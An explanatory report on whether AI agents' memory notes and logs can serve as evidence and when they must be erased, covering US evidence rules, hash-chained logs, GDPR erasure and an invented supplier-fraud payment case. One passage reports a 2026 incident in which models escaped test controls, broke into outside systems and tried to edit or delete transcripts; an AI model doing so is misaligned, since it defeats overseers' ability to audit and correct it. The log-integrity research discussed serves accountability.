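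The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets more detailed requirements in Special Publication 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls. An audit record should establish what type of event occurred, when and where, its source and outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. US federal agencies must apply the controls that their systems need, while private companies generally adopt them by choice or by contract.

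Identity is the difficult part for agents. If the purchasing agent used an employee's login, the accounting software would record that the employee made the payment. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization. The paper asked for ideas on this problem, including how to trace an agent's actions to a human authorisation, but imposed no requirements. NIST's catalogue also predates agent memory, so a company could record every field the catalogue lists and still omit the words the agent read.

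### Records that would explain the Day 20 payment

An investigator trying to understand the payment would want all of the following, though no single rule above would require the invented company to keep it all.

| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| Who allowed the agent to pay invoices, and up to what amount? | The permission settings in force on Day 20, and the approval behind them |
| What had staff told it to do? | Its standing instructions and the task it received that day |
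| Where did the account number come from? | The Day 1 email with its technical headers, the Day 1 session and the original version of the note |
| Did the agent read the note before paying? | The Day 20 session, including the text that the file tool returned |
| What else could have influenced it? | The rest of the input to the model, and the model's exact version |
| Did it skip a check? | The company's payment rules, and every tool call in order, including those that failed |
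| Where did the money go? | The payment request, accounting entry and bank confirmation, linked by a shared identifier |
| Did anyone know of the risk? | Earlier warnings, incidents and test results, with the replies |
| What did the company do when it found out? | A dated list of who stopped, copied or deleted what from Day 25 on |

The working memory store supplies only the note. An activity log would supply most of what the agent read and did, and the approvals and warnings are probably in email and meeting minutes.

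### Who asks, and with what force

The table includes the SEC's rule for broker-dealers for comparison.

| Who asks | For what | For how long | With what force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal prosecutors | A reliable account of human conduct and the system's actions | No set period | No new duty, but poor records can count against a company under investigation |
| EU authorities, from providers of high-risk AI | Built-in event recording, and the logs under the provider's control | At least six months, subject to other law | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
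| EU authorities, from deployers of high-risk AI | The automatic logs under the deployer's control | At least six months, subject to other law | Binding from the same dates |
| SEC, from broker-dealers | Listed classes of business records | Mostly three or six years | Binding now |
| ISO/IEC 42001 auditors | Event logs at least while the system is in use, unless the organisation justifies excluding the control | The organisation decides | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it |
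| Assessors using NIST's security controls | Who or what did what, when, where and with what outcome | The organisation decides, within any legal requirements | Binding on federal agencies, otherwise usually voluntary or contractual |

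## Can stored memory prove what an agent did?

A company can hold every record an investigator asks for and still be unable to prove what its agent did. Suppose the purchasing agent's Day 1 note reads: "Supplier's accounts office in Madrid confirmed new bank details. Pay future invoices to the account ending 4471." How far this note explains the Day 20 payment depends on four separate questions:

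- Is the note authentic? The agent must have written this text on Day 1, and nobody can have changed it since.
- Is it accurate? Someone in Madrid may or may not have confirmed anything.
- Is the set of records complete? The agent may have read or done something that left no trace.
- Did the note cause the payment?

An entry can pass one of these tests and fail another. The Day 1 note is authentic because the agent wrote it, but the bank details in it are false.

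### Getting a note into evidence

Authenticity is the easiest of the four to establish in court. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a), a party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is what the party claims. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, calls this a low standard (*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). Testimony from an engineer who exported the note and can explain how the export worked would probably meet it. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can instead describe a process or system and show that it "produces an accurate result".

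Under Rule 902, a qualified person's written certificate can authenticate electronic evidence without the engineer having to testify in court. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generated, and Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data. To certify a copy, the person usually compares its digital fingerprint with the original's. The other side may still object that the information is unreliable.

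"Accurate result" is hard to apply to agent memory because the storage system may return exactly the text the agent saved, even though the model misread the email it was summarizing. A careful certificate would therefore cover only the accuracy of the storage, not the accuracy of the summary.

Hearsay is a person's statement, made outside the current trial or hearing, that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude it, with many exceptions. The federal rules define a statement as a person's assertion, so the definition doesn't cover words that software composes. Furman's report also describes the hearsay rule as a poor fit for AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

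That doesn't cover statements by people whom a note paraphrases. If an agent's note reads "warehouse manager reports that the pallets arrived wet", and the company offers it to prove that the pallets were wet, the company is relying on the manager's word, even though software rewrote it. The hearsay rule also depends on why the evidence is offered. If the supplier offers the Day 1 note only to show what was in the agent's memory, and not to prove that the bank details were correct, the rule doesn't exclude it.

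The business-records exception, Rule 803(6), might make the warehouse note admissible. It covers a record made at about the time of an event by someone with knowledge of it, or from information that such a person supplied. The business must have kept the record in the course of its regular activity and must make such records as a regular practice. The manager saw the pallets and reports damage as part of the job, and the agent may save notes like this every day.

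The exception would not cover the claims in the fraudulent email. Courts have traditionally required the person who supplied the information to have a business duty to report it, and a fraudster has none. A judge can also exclude a record if the opponent shows that its source or method of preparation is untrustworthy, and an opponent could raise this objection to any summary a model wrote unsupervised. A New York state court, where the supplier would probably sue, applies its own evidence law but has a similar exception.

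### The stalled rule on AI evidence

The committee has spent three years considering whether AI needs its own evidence rules. Its proposed Rule 707 would have required machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony. The committee received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

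On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now. Its redraft refers to "artificial intelligence" and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Any version is more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether it needs the rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

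Even if Rule 707 took effect, it would apply to little agent memory, because it covers only output that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it. A saved account number would not count, but a saved conclusion that a supplier's invoices fit a pattern of fraud might. Record-keeping would matter for that kind of entry, because the committee expects judges, in its draft commentary, to review what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

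The committee is also holding in reserve a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes. A party who alleges that an item is an AI fabrication would first have to offer evidence of that. The party relying on the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. The draft covers text, so it could apply to a forged log. Since a model also writes an agent's genuine notes, the dispute would have to be about whether someone faked them, not just whether AI wrote them. The committee sees little urgency because only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

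### Entries that nobody asked for

A signed letter is good evidence against its signer because the signer chose or approved the words. No person does this for most entries in ChatGPT's memory. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 2,050 memory entries from the chat histories of 80 people, who obtained their data from OpenAI under the GDPR and donated it. The researchers searched the message that triggered each entry for phrases such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory". They found an explicit request in 84 cases, or 4 percent, and attributed the other 96 percent to ChatGPT.

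The exact figure may be too high, because a keyword search misses requests such as "from now on, call me Sam". The search terms that the paper lists are also in English, while 48 of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same split in a larger set, where 95.36 percent of 7,051 memory updates were automatic and the rest followed a direct command. Even if both studies missed half of the requests, ChatGPT would still have made about nine in ten entries without being asked.

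An entry that nobody requested can still be accurate. Dash and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, compare each entry with the user's history. It rated 77 percent as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logically inferred, and 9 percent as weakly supported or unsupported. The 9 percent is probably too high, because GPT-4o had no access to files that users had uploaded. The paper also describes 84 percent of memories as directly grounded in what users wrote, but that figure is an average share of matching words. A note that dropped the word "not" from a user's statement would still score perfectly.

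These errors could mislead a court. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. Another user, apparently working on a fictional character, asked it to change someone's occupation to something more interesting than travel writer. ChatGPT saved that the person's occupation "has been changed to a creative director", which looks like a fact about a real person's career when read without the conversation.

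An overall accuracy of 80 or 90 percent is good enough for recommending music but less reassuring in a trial, where the lawyers will fight over one particular entry. A later entry that repeats an earlier one doesn't help much either. Dash and colleagues found signs that existing memories shape new ones, so two matching entries may share a single mistake. An opponent might argue that a user accepted an entry by leaving it in place, but that argument is weak if the user never saw the entry.

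These studies cover a consumer chatbot, and nobody appears to have measured the same things for business agents. Authorship is at least as big a problem for them, since a purchasing agent writes working notes without anyone dictating them.

### A hash chain with three entries

Showing that nobody has altered a record is a more tractable problem than showing that it is true. The usual tool is a hash chain, a log in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before. The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from the text, and changing a single character produces a different code. Here is a chain for the purchasing agent, with invented and much shortened fingerprints:

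| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 1: saved supplier note from email | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Day 20, 09:02: opened supplier note | 7c1e | 03ab |
| 3 | Day 20, 09:03: paid $48,000 to account ending 4471 | 03ab | e94f |

The software computes each entry's fingerprint from its text and the previous entry's fingerprint. If an employee changes entry 2 on Day 25 to "opened supplier note and telephoned supplier to check", its fingerprint becomes 5d20. Entry 3 still contains entry 2's original fingerprint, 03ab, so anyone who checks the chain will find the mismatch.

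An employee with full control of the log can alter an entry and then repair the chain. The employee puts 5d20 into entry 3, which changes that entry's fingerprint from e94f to 21b8. No later entry depends on that fingerprint, so the false chain now verifies. An ordinary computer could make the same repair across a million entries in seconds. A digital signature doesn't help if the employee also controls the signing key.

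The remedy is to give the latest fingerprint to someone outside the company. If the company had sent e94f to an independent timestamping service on the evening of Day 20, the rewritten chain would end in 21b8 and the fraud would show. The service never needs to see the entries. Timing is important, because a company that sends its first fingerprint on Day 30 has only fixed the false version in place. (An ordinary chain also breaks when a company lawfully erases an entry, though some designs allow for this.)

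Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, lists other places to deposit fingerprints, including public transparency logs and blockchains. An append-only log that the operator runs itself is a poor substitute, because an outsider must still trust the operator. To show why the evidence should be kept out of the agents' reach, Brömme cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped the controls on an internal security test and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete the transcripts.

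An outside fingerprint proves that a particular text existed by a certain time and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove who wrote the text, whether it is true, or whether the logging software captured what really happened. A compromised logger could discard the real message and send the fingerprint of a harmless one. The fingerprint will also fail to match if the company later exports the same entry with its fields in a different order, so the record will look altered even though its content is the same.

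### What a verified log can leave out

Even a perfectly preserved log may omit some of an agent's actions. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this with two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two emails, both with a person's approval, and logs both. In the other, it also sends a third email without approval and doesn't log it. The log is identical in both histories, as are its signatures, its hash chain and any fingerprint that an outsider holds. No sound rule based only on the log can therefore establish that a person approved every email.

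The mathematics is simple, but its consequence is easy to overlook when a vendor advertises tamper-proof logs. One authenticated email without an approval refutes the claim that the agent sent only approved emails, provided the record of approvals is complete. Supporting the claim takes evidence that would have exposed any unapproved email, normally a record that the agent and its operators don't write, such as the log of a mail gateway that every message must pass through.

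Zhao illustrates this with an invented case. An agent's signed, chained log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments for March, but the gateway's log lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the extra email by another path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The verdict on that email should be "undecidable" until another record shows who sent it. Zhao has not tested the method on a real agent.

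Zhao cites an experiment, *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), that tested a real harness, the software that runs an agent by calling tools on the model's behalf and usually also writes the record of the run. The researchers added a hash chain to the log of Aider, a coding tool, and then made Aider write false records. In 14 runs it left the model's reply out of the log, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the log was already false when the harness computed the fingerprints.

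The researchers also kept a ledger outside the harness that recorded every request to the model and every reply, along with the processes the agent started and the files it changed. Software then compared the ledger with the harness's log and caught all 28. It classed anything found only in the ledger as an omission, and anything found only in the log as a fabrication or an alteration.

Dai and colleagues call this the easiest of their tests, since they knew in advance what was false. Two others are closer to an auditor's position:

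| Test | Alterations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Records from a second vendor's model | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 under the exceptions named in advance; 1 of 115 after the researchers added more |
| Records from a third vendor's model, with every rule fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The later result is the more convincing one, because nobody could adjust the rules after seeing the records.

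Reading the log carefully cannot replace keeping a separate ledger. Of three AI models, the one best at telling altered records from unaltered ones flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the unaltered ones. A majority vote of human readers flagged 37 percent and 10 percent. A juror reading a neatly formatted agent log would probably do no better.

Records can also have gaps when no one intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used research tool that the team ran unmodified, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs. When the model made several calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply without recording either the reply or the rejection. The team also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

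The experiments covered five coding tools on tasks of at most seven minutes, and none involved a memory store that lasts between sessions. The outside ledger also offers no protection if the operator rewrites it. To check for this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the ledger byte for byte. A company that uses zero data retention can't make this comparison because the provider keeps no copies.

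### From reading a note to acting on it

A complete log may show that an agent opened a note and then made a payment, but this order does not prove that the note caused the payment. The agent read other things in the same session, and any of them might have led it to make the payment.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, distinguishes influence from support. Information influences an action if it helped cause it, and supports the action if it gives a good reason for it. A false memory can cause an action without supporting it, as the Day 1 note did. A log of what the agent read can help establish influence, but establishing support requires checking the content against the facts.

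Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the whole chain from source to action, and few systems that report tamper-evident records. They chose works by following citations and had no independent second coder, so they may have missed relevant systems. But their finding fits what Ding and colleagues found about the missing link between entries and decisions.

Without such a link, the best available test is to rerun the session with the note removed or corrected. The company would need the settings and session records that a legal hold should have preserved, and would have to repeat the run many times because a model can respond differently to the same input. A consistent change in behaviour would be good evidence that the note mattered, though only indirect evidence about the original session. Asking the agent why it paid is a weaker test, because it writes its explanation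 afterwards and may give a plausible reason that isn't the real one.

### The Day 1 note and the Day 20 payment

| Question | What the note contributes | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is it authentic? | The text, and a saved version attributed to the Day 1 session | A certified export, or a fingerprint that an outsider received before Day 25 |
| Is it accurate? | Nothing beyond its own claim | The original email, the supplier's real bank details, and telephone records |
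| Are the records complete? | Nothing | The bank's list of payments, and an outside record of what the agent read and did |
| Did it cause the payment? | A matching account number | The Day 20 session, and reruns without the note |

Where the company keeps the note affects how easily it can prove the note is authentic. On Anthropic's hosted service, Anthropic's software writes the version history, and the company can redact an old version but not reword it. If the company instead used the memory tool and kept the files on its own disks, an opponent could fairly ask what stopped an employee from editing them.

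The word "confirmed" shows the risk of relying on a summary. If the email only asked the company to update its records, the agent's paraphrase would wrongly suggest that someone had verified the new account. The company might be tempted to present the note as proof of a check, but the email and the absence of any call to Madrid would defeat that argument.

The bank can help check whether the agent's log is complete, because every payment passes through the bank. If its statement shows 31 payments on Day 20 and the log shows 30, the log is missing a payment. A matching count is only partial reassurance, because the bank has no record of what the agent read. If the agent opened a second note warning of fraud and paid anyway, but the harness didn't log that it opened the note, neither the bank statement nor the Day 1 note would reveal the omission.

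The account number is the strongest clue to what caused the payment. A full account number is too long to guess, so if it appears in the note and then in the payment request, the agent almost certainly copied it from somewhere in that session. The note is the obvious source unless the fraudster also sent an invoice with the same number. In that case, the agent might have paid the wrong account even without the note, and only rerunning it with each document removed in turn could separate the effects of the note and the invoice.

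The supplier can probably win without any of this, because it only has to show that it delivered the goods and never received the money. The company has more need to prove cause. If its defence is that an intruder sent the email from the supplier's hacked account, it must connect that email to the note and the note to the payment.

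## When does a person have a right to have agent memory erased?

A saved note that names a person can help a company show who told its agent what, but the named person may have a right to have it deleted. Article 17 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, gives people a right to erasure on six grounds, subject to five exceptions. When the employee in Madrid asks for erasure on Day 40, the company may have to delete some copies of the note but be allowed to keep others.

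### Which memories are personal data?

Personal data is any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. A note can therefore be personal data without containing a name. "The supplier's accounts clerk in Madrid prefers morning calls" qualifies if the supplier has only one such clerk. An embedding can also be personal data if the database links it to the passage it came from, because the company can then connect it to the person. Summaries and inferences about a person count too, even if they are wrong.

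Suppose the purchasing agent's note names the employee as the sender of the new bank details. The name and the claim about who sent the details are both the employee's personal data. The account number probably isn't, because the account belongs to someone else.

Article 5 limits what a company may keep even if nobody asks for erasure. Its storage limitation principle allows a company to keep data that identifies people only for as long as the company's purposes require. Its accuracy principle requires the company to take every reasonable step to erase or correct, without delay, data that is inaccurate "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed".

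Those last words matter for the Day 1 note because it is false as an instruction for paying invoices but accurate as a record of what the agent had stored on Day 1. The company may therefore have a duty to delete the note from the working memory store and a good reason to keep a copy in an evidence file.

### Who has to answer the request?

The duty to erase falls on the controller, which decides why and how to process the data. A company can't pass this duty to its agent. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office rejects treating agents as legal entities, even if organisations try to blame them for errors.

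The invented company is the controller of its agent's notes, and Anthropic, which hosts them, is normally a processor acting on the company's behalf. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), also classifies an outside provider that runs a whole agent for a controller as a processor. The AEPD warns that a provider may also use the data for its own purposes, such as security or retraining models. The provider is probably a controller for those uses, so erasing the company's copy might leave the provider's copy in place.

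The GDPR applies to data that a company processes in the context of an EU office's activities, wherever the servers are. If the Madrid office buys from this supplier, the GDPR covers the note even if it is stored on an American server. If only the New York office dealt with the supplier, the employee's position would be much weaker. The employee's presence in Spain would then help only if the company offered them goods or services there, or monitored their behaviour there.

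### People in someone else's memory

The employee never used the purchasing agent and may not know that it saved anything. Under Article 14, a company that obtains personal data from a source other than the person must normally tell them within a month and say where the data came from. The company should have contacted the employee by about Day 31, unless it could show that this would take disproportionate effort. A person can also request access to the data and any available information about its source. If the agent's note has no provenance, the company may be unable to say where the data came from.

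The right to erasure is harder to use when a consumer assistant stores information about someone other than its user. Suppose a user tells an assistant that a friend called Anna has diabetes, and the assistant saves this. The GDPR exempts the user's own purely personal activity, but not the company that provides the assistant. Anna might never learn that the entry exists. If she did, she could ask the provider to erase it, but the provider may be unable to tell whether she is the Anna it describes. Under Article 11, a controller that can show it cannot identify the person need not act on the request unless the person supplies more information. Anna would probably have to name her friend.

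The entry may be unlawful anyway. The GDPR prohibits processing health data unless a listed condition applies, such as explicit consent, which Anna has not given.

### Grounds and exceptions

Article 17 requires erasure without undue delay on any of these grounds:

| Ground | Example in agent memory |
|---|---|
| The controller no longer needs the data for its purposes | A travel-booking agent keeps a guest's passport number after the trip |
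| The person withdraws consent, and no other legal ground exists | A shopper no longer wants the profile they agreed to |
| The person objects, and the controller has no overriding reason to continue | A customer objects to an agent's notes on their spending |
| The processing was unlawful | An agent saves an applicant's religion when no condition permits it |
| EU or national law requires erasure | A statute sets a deletion date for a class of records |
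| An online service collected a child's data on the basis of consent | A tutoring agent keeps notes on a pupil |

The employee can rely on the first ground for the live note, since the company doesn't need false bank details to pay its suppliers. Withdrawing consent is irrelevant because the company never asked for consent.

The five exceptions cover processing that is necessary for:

- freedom of expression and information
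- a legal obligation under EU or member-state law, or an official task in the public interest
- public health
- archiving, research or statistics, where erasure would seriously impair the work
- establishing, exercising or defending legal claims

Each exception applies only "to the extent that processing is necessary". If a lawsuit requires one note from a folder, the exception for legal claims doesn't cover the rest of the folder.

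The exception for legal obligations can cover ordinary business records. Spain's Commercial Code, for example, requires businesses to keep correspondence and supporting documents for six years. If that duty binds the Madrid office, it probably covers the email with the false details and the record of the payment. It is less clear whether it covers a note software wrote for itself. Once the AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems applies, it would also fall under the exception.

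### A US hold against a European erasure request

A duty to preserve evidence under US law is not an obligation under "Union or Member State law", so it falls outside the legal-obligation exception. Article 6, which lists the legal bases for processing personal data, has the same limit. The UK's version of Article 17 similarly covers only obligations under domestic law.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, takes the same approach to foreign demands for disclosure. Its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) state that a foreign authority's request is not in itself a legal basis for processing. An international agreement can give such a request legal force in the EU. Without one, a company may be able to rely on its legitimate interests, but only in exceptional circumstances.

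A company under a US hold therefore needs both the exception for legal claims and a legal basis such as legitimate interests. The wording of the exception helps the company because it has no geographical limit and isn't confined to claims already filed. The legal-obligation exception in the same list does have a geographical limit, which suggests the drafters left it out of this one deliberately.

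The law firm Kennedys argues in *OpenAI and the cross-border data dilemma* that the GDPR does not allow indefinite retention based solely on the possibility of litigation abroad. The firm accepts that legitimate interests may justify keeping data temporarily, but doubts that they provide a lasting basis once a person has explicitly asked for erasure.

According to JD Supra's *GDPR*, the EDPB considers that a person's rights would usually outweigh a company's interest in avoiding sanctions by complying with a foreign law enforcement request. That position applies less clearly to a civil suit, where the company also needs the evidence to defend itself.

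*Commentary on Managing International Legal Holds* (2023), by a working group of the US legal research institute The Sedona Conference, argues that a stricter US duty to preserve data makes it easier to show that keeping the data is necessary. Taken to its extreme, this argument would let American courts decide what European law treats as necessary, which the limit on the legal-obligation exception seems designed to prevent. But a company that may lose a case because it deleted a note does need that note for its defence, even if the duty to keep it comes from US law.

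The exception is therefore strong for the Day 1 note, which concerns an identified payment and a supplier that is still unpaid. It would be weak for the agent's entire memory, kept in case somebody sues. It is also harder to justify for people who are not involved in a dispute, such as most of the ChatGPT users whose deleted conversations OpenAI had to preserve in 2025.

Even a justified hold doesn't authorise the company to send the data to the United States. If a New York parent company asks a separate Madrid subsidiary for its copy of the data, the transfer needs its own justification under the GDPR. The Sedona Conference describes Spain's preservation duties as limited, so staff in Madrid may find the hold unfamiliar.

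### Restriction: storing a note without using it

Article 18 of the GDPR offers a middle course between erasing data and continuing to use it. A person can demand restriction in four situations:

- They dispute the data's accuracy, and the controller needs time to check it.
- The processing is unlawful, but they prefer restriction to erasure.
- The controller no longer needs the data, but they need it for a legal claim.
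- They have objected to the processing, and the controller is still considering whether its reasons override theirs.

The controller can then store the data but otherwise use it only with the person's consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights, or for an important public interest. It must tell the person before lifting the restriction.

Restriction is the closest legal counterpart of quarantine. The company should remove a restricted supplier note from the agent's folder and search index so that the agent can't keep using it to decide payments. Labelling the note "restricted" would not be enough if the agent could still open the file. Restriction also limits what people may do. A lawyer preparing the defence can read the note, but a manager can't use it to decide whether to keep dealing with the employee.

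Restriction may suit the employee better than erasure. If their employer suspects them of sending the false bank details, the note and the original email could help clear them.

Spain's 2018 data protection act requires a stricter form of separation. A controller that erases data must first "block" it, setting it aside so that nobody can process or even view it except to give it to courts, prosecutors or other competent authorities. The controller must destroy the data once any liability arising from the processing has expired. A company that also needs a note for its own defence should keep a separate restricted copy under the legal-claims exception, because blocking could prevent its own lawyers from accessing the note.

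### What the Spanish and UK regulators advise

In its February 2026 guidance, the AEPD distinguishes an agent's working memory from its logs, but expects companies to be able to handle access and erasure requests for both.

A company can keep all of an agent's memory in one repository and let the agent choose what to use, or divide it by purpose, case and user. The AEPD wants at least the contexts of different processing activities kept apart, though it doesn't require the finest division everywhere. Dividing memory makes erasure easier. If the purchasing agent keeps one folder per supplier, staff know where to look for the employee's name. In a single shared store, they have to search everything, including notes that identify the employee only by job.

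The AEPD also advises companies to:

- set strict retention periods for different categories of data, according to what each component needs
- make memory searchable, so that staff can erase or restrict entries and trace who accessed them
- let users turn persistent memory off where appropriate
- remove unused or outdated entries and unnecessary login credentials

It notes that turning memory off is different from prompting an agent to disregard what it has stored. The prompt leaves the data in place, and the agent might still use it.

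The AEPD says logs allow people to audit an agent but can also become a way to monitor the staff who use it. If one language model serves several activities, its logs can collect information about people from all of them. The AEPD therefore recommends zero or near-zero data retention for the shared model, with content recorded separately for each activity. The company still has an audit trail, and can find and erase one person's data without searching a log of everything the model has processed.

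The ICO's views are more tentative. Its January 2026 report is expressly neither guidance nor a statement of formal regulatory expectations, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*. In its summary, the ICO lists among the main findings that an agent's design affects how people can exercise their rights. Its example is a lettings company whose agent judges a prospective tenant using incorrect information. If the agent has drawn on many sources and made further inferences, both the original error and its effects may be hard to find and correct.

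The ICO also warns organisations against giving an agent access to information merely because it might be useful later. That advice conflicts with a common reason for giving agents memory, which is that nobody knows in advance which details will be useful.

### How companies handle erasure in practice

Companies struggle with erasure even without agents. For the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), 32 authorities examined how organisations handled erasure requests during 2025. Nine ran formal investigations and 23 began with fact-finding. They contacted 7,943 controllers and processed answers from 764, including 431 in the public sector.

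Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average". The EDPB identified seven recurring problems:

| Problem | What the authorities found |
|---|---|
| Internal procedures | 17 authorities reported missing, incomplete or rarely reviewed procedures |
| Training | Staff sometimes failed to recognise an erasure request |
| Information for the public | 13 authorities found that some controllers explained the right poorly or not at all |
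| Exceptions | Some controllers applied them automatically, without considering the individual case |
| Retention periods | One controller applied its longest period to every activity |
| Backups | Half of the responding authorities raised concerns |
| Anonymisation | Some controllers only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes |

Some of these mistakes would be easy to repeat with agent memory. One controller thought the right to erasure did not cover personal data in emails by default. Others treated closing a user's account as erasure but kept the data in their internal systems. A company could make the same mistake by deleting a chat but keeping the memories its agent derived from it.

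The EDPB accepts that altering backups may not always be advisable, because a company needs them intact after an attack. A company that leaves its backups unaltered should keep track of erasure requests and apply them again if it restores a backup. Otherwise, restoring a memory store could bring back the employee's name weeks after the company told them it had been erased.

Anonymisation can replace deletion only if nobody can still identify the person. Changing the employee's name to "Contact 17" doesn't achieve this if the company keeps a list of who Contact 17 is. Even without that list, someone might be able to identify the employee from the date, the supplier and the job title.

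These findings are better evidence of common mistakes than of how often they occur. Each authority chose which controllers to survey, response rates varied widely, and many answers came from voluntary questionnaires. Most of the controllers had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, so their procedures were largely untested. The EDPB surveyed controllers in general, so companies that run agents might do better or worse.

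### California's narrower right

The California Consumer Privacy Act also gives people a right to deletion, but this right differs from the GDPR's in ways that matter for agent memory.

| | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | People whose data falls under the GDPR | California residents, against businesses above certain thresholds |
| What it covers | Any personal data about them, on one of six grounds | Personal information that the business collected from them, with no ground needed |
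| Time to respond | One month, plus two more if necessary | 45 days, plus 45 more if necessary |
| US legal hold | Must rest on the exception for legal claims | Falls under exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims |
| Backups | No specific rule in Article 17 | The business may wait until it restores the backup, or next uses it for a commercial purpose |

The words "collected from" could exclude much of what an agent stores. If a Californian customer tells an agent her address, she can ask the business to delete it. If the agent infers from her orders that she is short of money, the business can argue that it created this information rather than collected it from her. Its argument would be even stronger if the note were based on a stranger's email, so the employee in Madrid would probably have no right to have the Day 1 note deleted even if they lived in Los Angeles.

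California also has exceptions for completing a transaction, security, fixing errors, and internal uses reasonably in line with the customer's expectations. A business could try to fit much of an agent's memory under the last exception. But since 2025 the act has stated that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems capable of outputting it. This makes it harder to argue that an embedding is only a list of numbers rather than personal information.

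### The Day 40 request

The company should first check that the request is genuine. The GDPR lets the company ask for more information if it reasonably doubts the person's identity. Here, someone has already sent a false email in the employee's name, and a fraudster who wanted the evidence destroyed could send an erasure request in the same way. Calling the employee on a number the company had before Day 1 would be a proportionate check.

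It can then deal with the copies separately, assuming that staff followed the defensible first hour on Day 25 and exported the evidence.

| Copy | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The note in the working memory store, if it is still there | Erase | It is false, and the company doesn't need it to pay suppliers |
| Summaries and embeddings made from the note | Erase, or rebuild without the employee's data | The same |
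| The exported note, its versions, the relevant sessions and the email | Keep, with access limited to those handling the dispute | Legal claims |
| Other notes about the employee, such as holiday dates | Erase unless the company still needs them | The dispute doesn't make them necessary |
| Backups | Let them expire, and repeat the erasure after any restoration | Altering a backup may damage it |
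| Copies that a provider keeps for its own purposes | Ask the provider, and tell the employee whom to contact | The provider may be a separate controller |

If the employee did not send the email, the company should attach a correction to the evidence copy. Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, including by adding a supplementary statement. The original wording should stay visible because it shows what the agent read.

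The company must respond without undue delay and normally within a month, so by about Day 70. The supplier will have sued by then, but the company shouldn't delay its reply until the lawsuit gives it a stronger reason to keep data. The reply should explain what the company has erased, what it is keeping and why, and tell the employee that they can complain to the AEPD or go to court. The company must also notify anyone to whom it disclosed the erased or restricted data, such as an outside bookkeeper, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

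The exception for legal claims lasts only as long as the company needs the evidence. Once the case has settled or the last appeal is over, the company must erase its restricted copy unless another duty requires keeping it, such as Spain's six-year rule for business correspondence. The company should put a review date on the file when the hold begins, because the agent no longer reads the copy and people are unlikely to come across it.

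## Does deleting a memory remove its effects?

If the company honours the Day 40 request and deletes the live supplier note, its agent may still mention the employee the next day, because it can usually find the name elsewhere. Researchers have tested this on commercial chatbots and on small purpose-built agents. How much they could recover depended mostly on which copies they had deleted.

### Where deleted information survives

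*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells an assistant her new door code. That evening the assistant writes the code into a saved fact and a summary of the day. A week later it uses the summary to write a profile entry. If Alice then deletes her original message, all three derived entries still contain the code.

After a fact is deleted from memory, an assistant that can search old chats may still find it in them. A session that is already running also has its own copies. The agent may have made plans based on the fact, and the software that runs the model caches its calculations on text the model has already read. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) deleted the saved record while an agent was working. The agent still revealed the information in 86 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the test, exactly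 as often as when they deleted nothing.

Storage systems also leave traces of deleted data. Databases often keep deleted rows in pages they have not yet reused, and backups made before the deletion still contain the data. Some vector databases mark an embedding as deleted without erasing it, and *Ghost Vectors* (2026) reports that software can reconstruct the content behind such an embedding in about 31 milliseconds. Ameur and colleagues also read the code of mem0, an open-source memory layer for agents, and found that version 2.2.1 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

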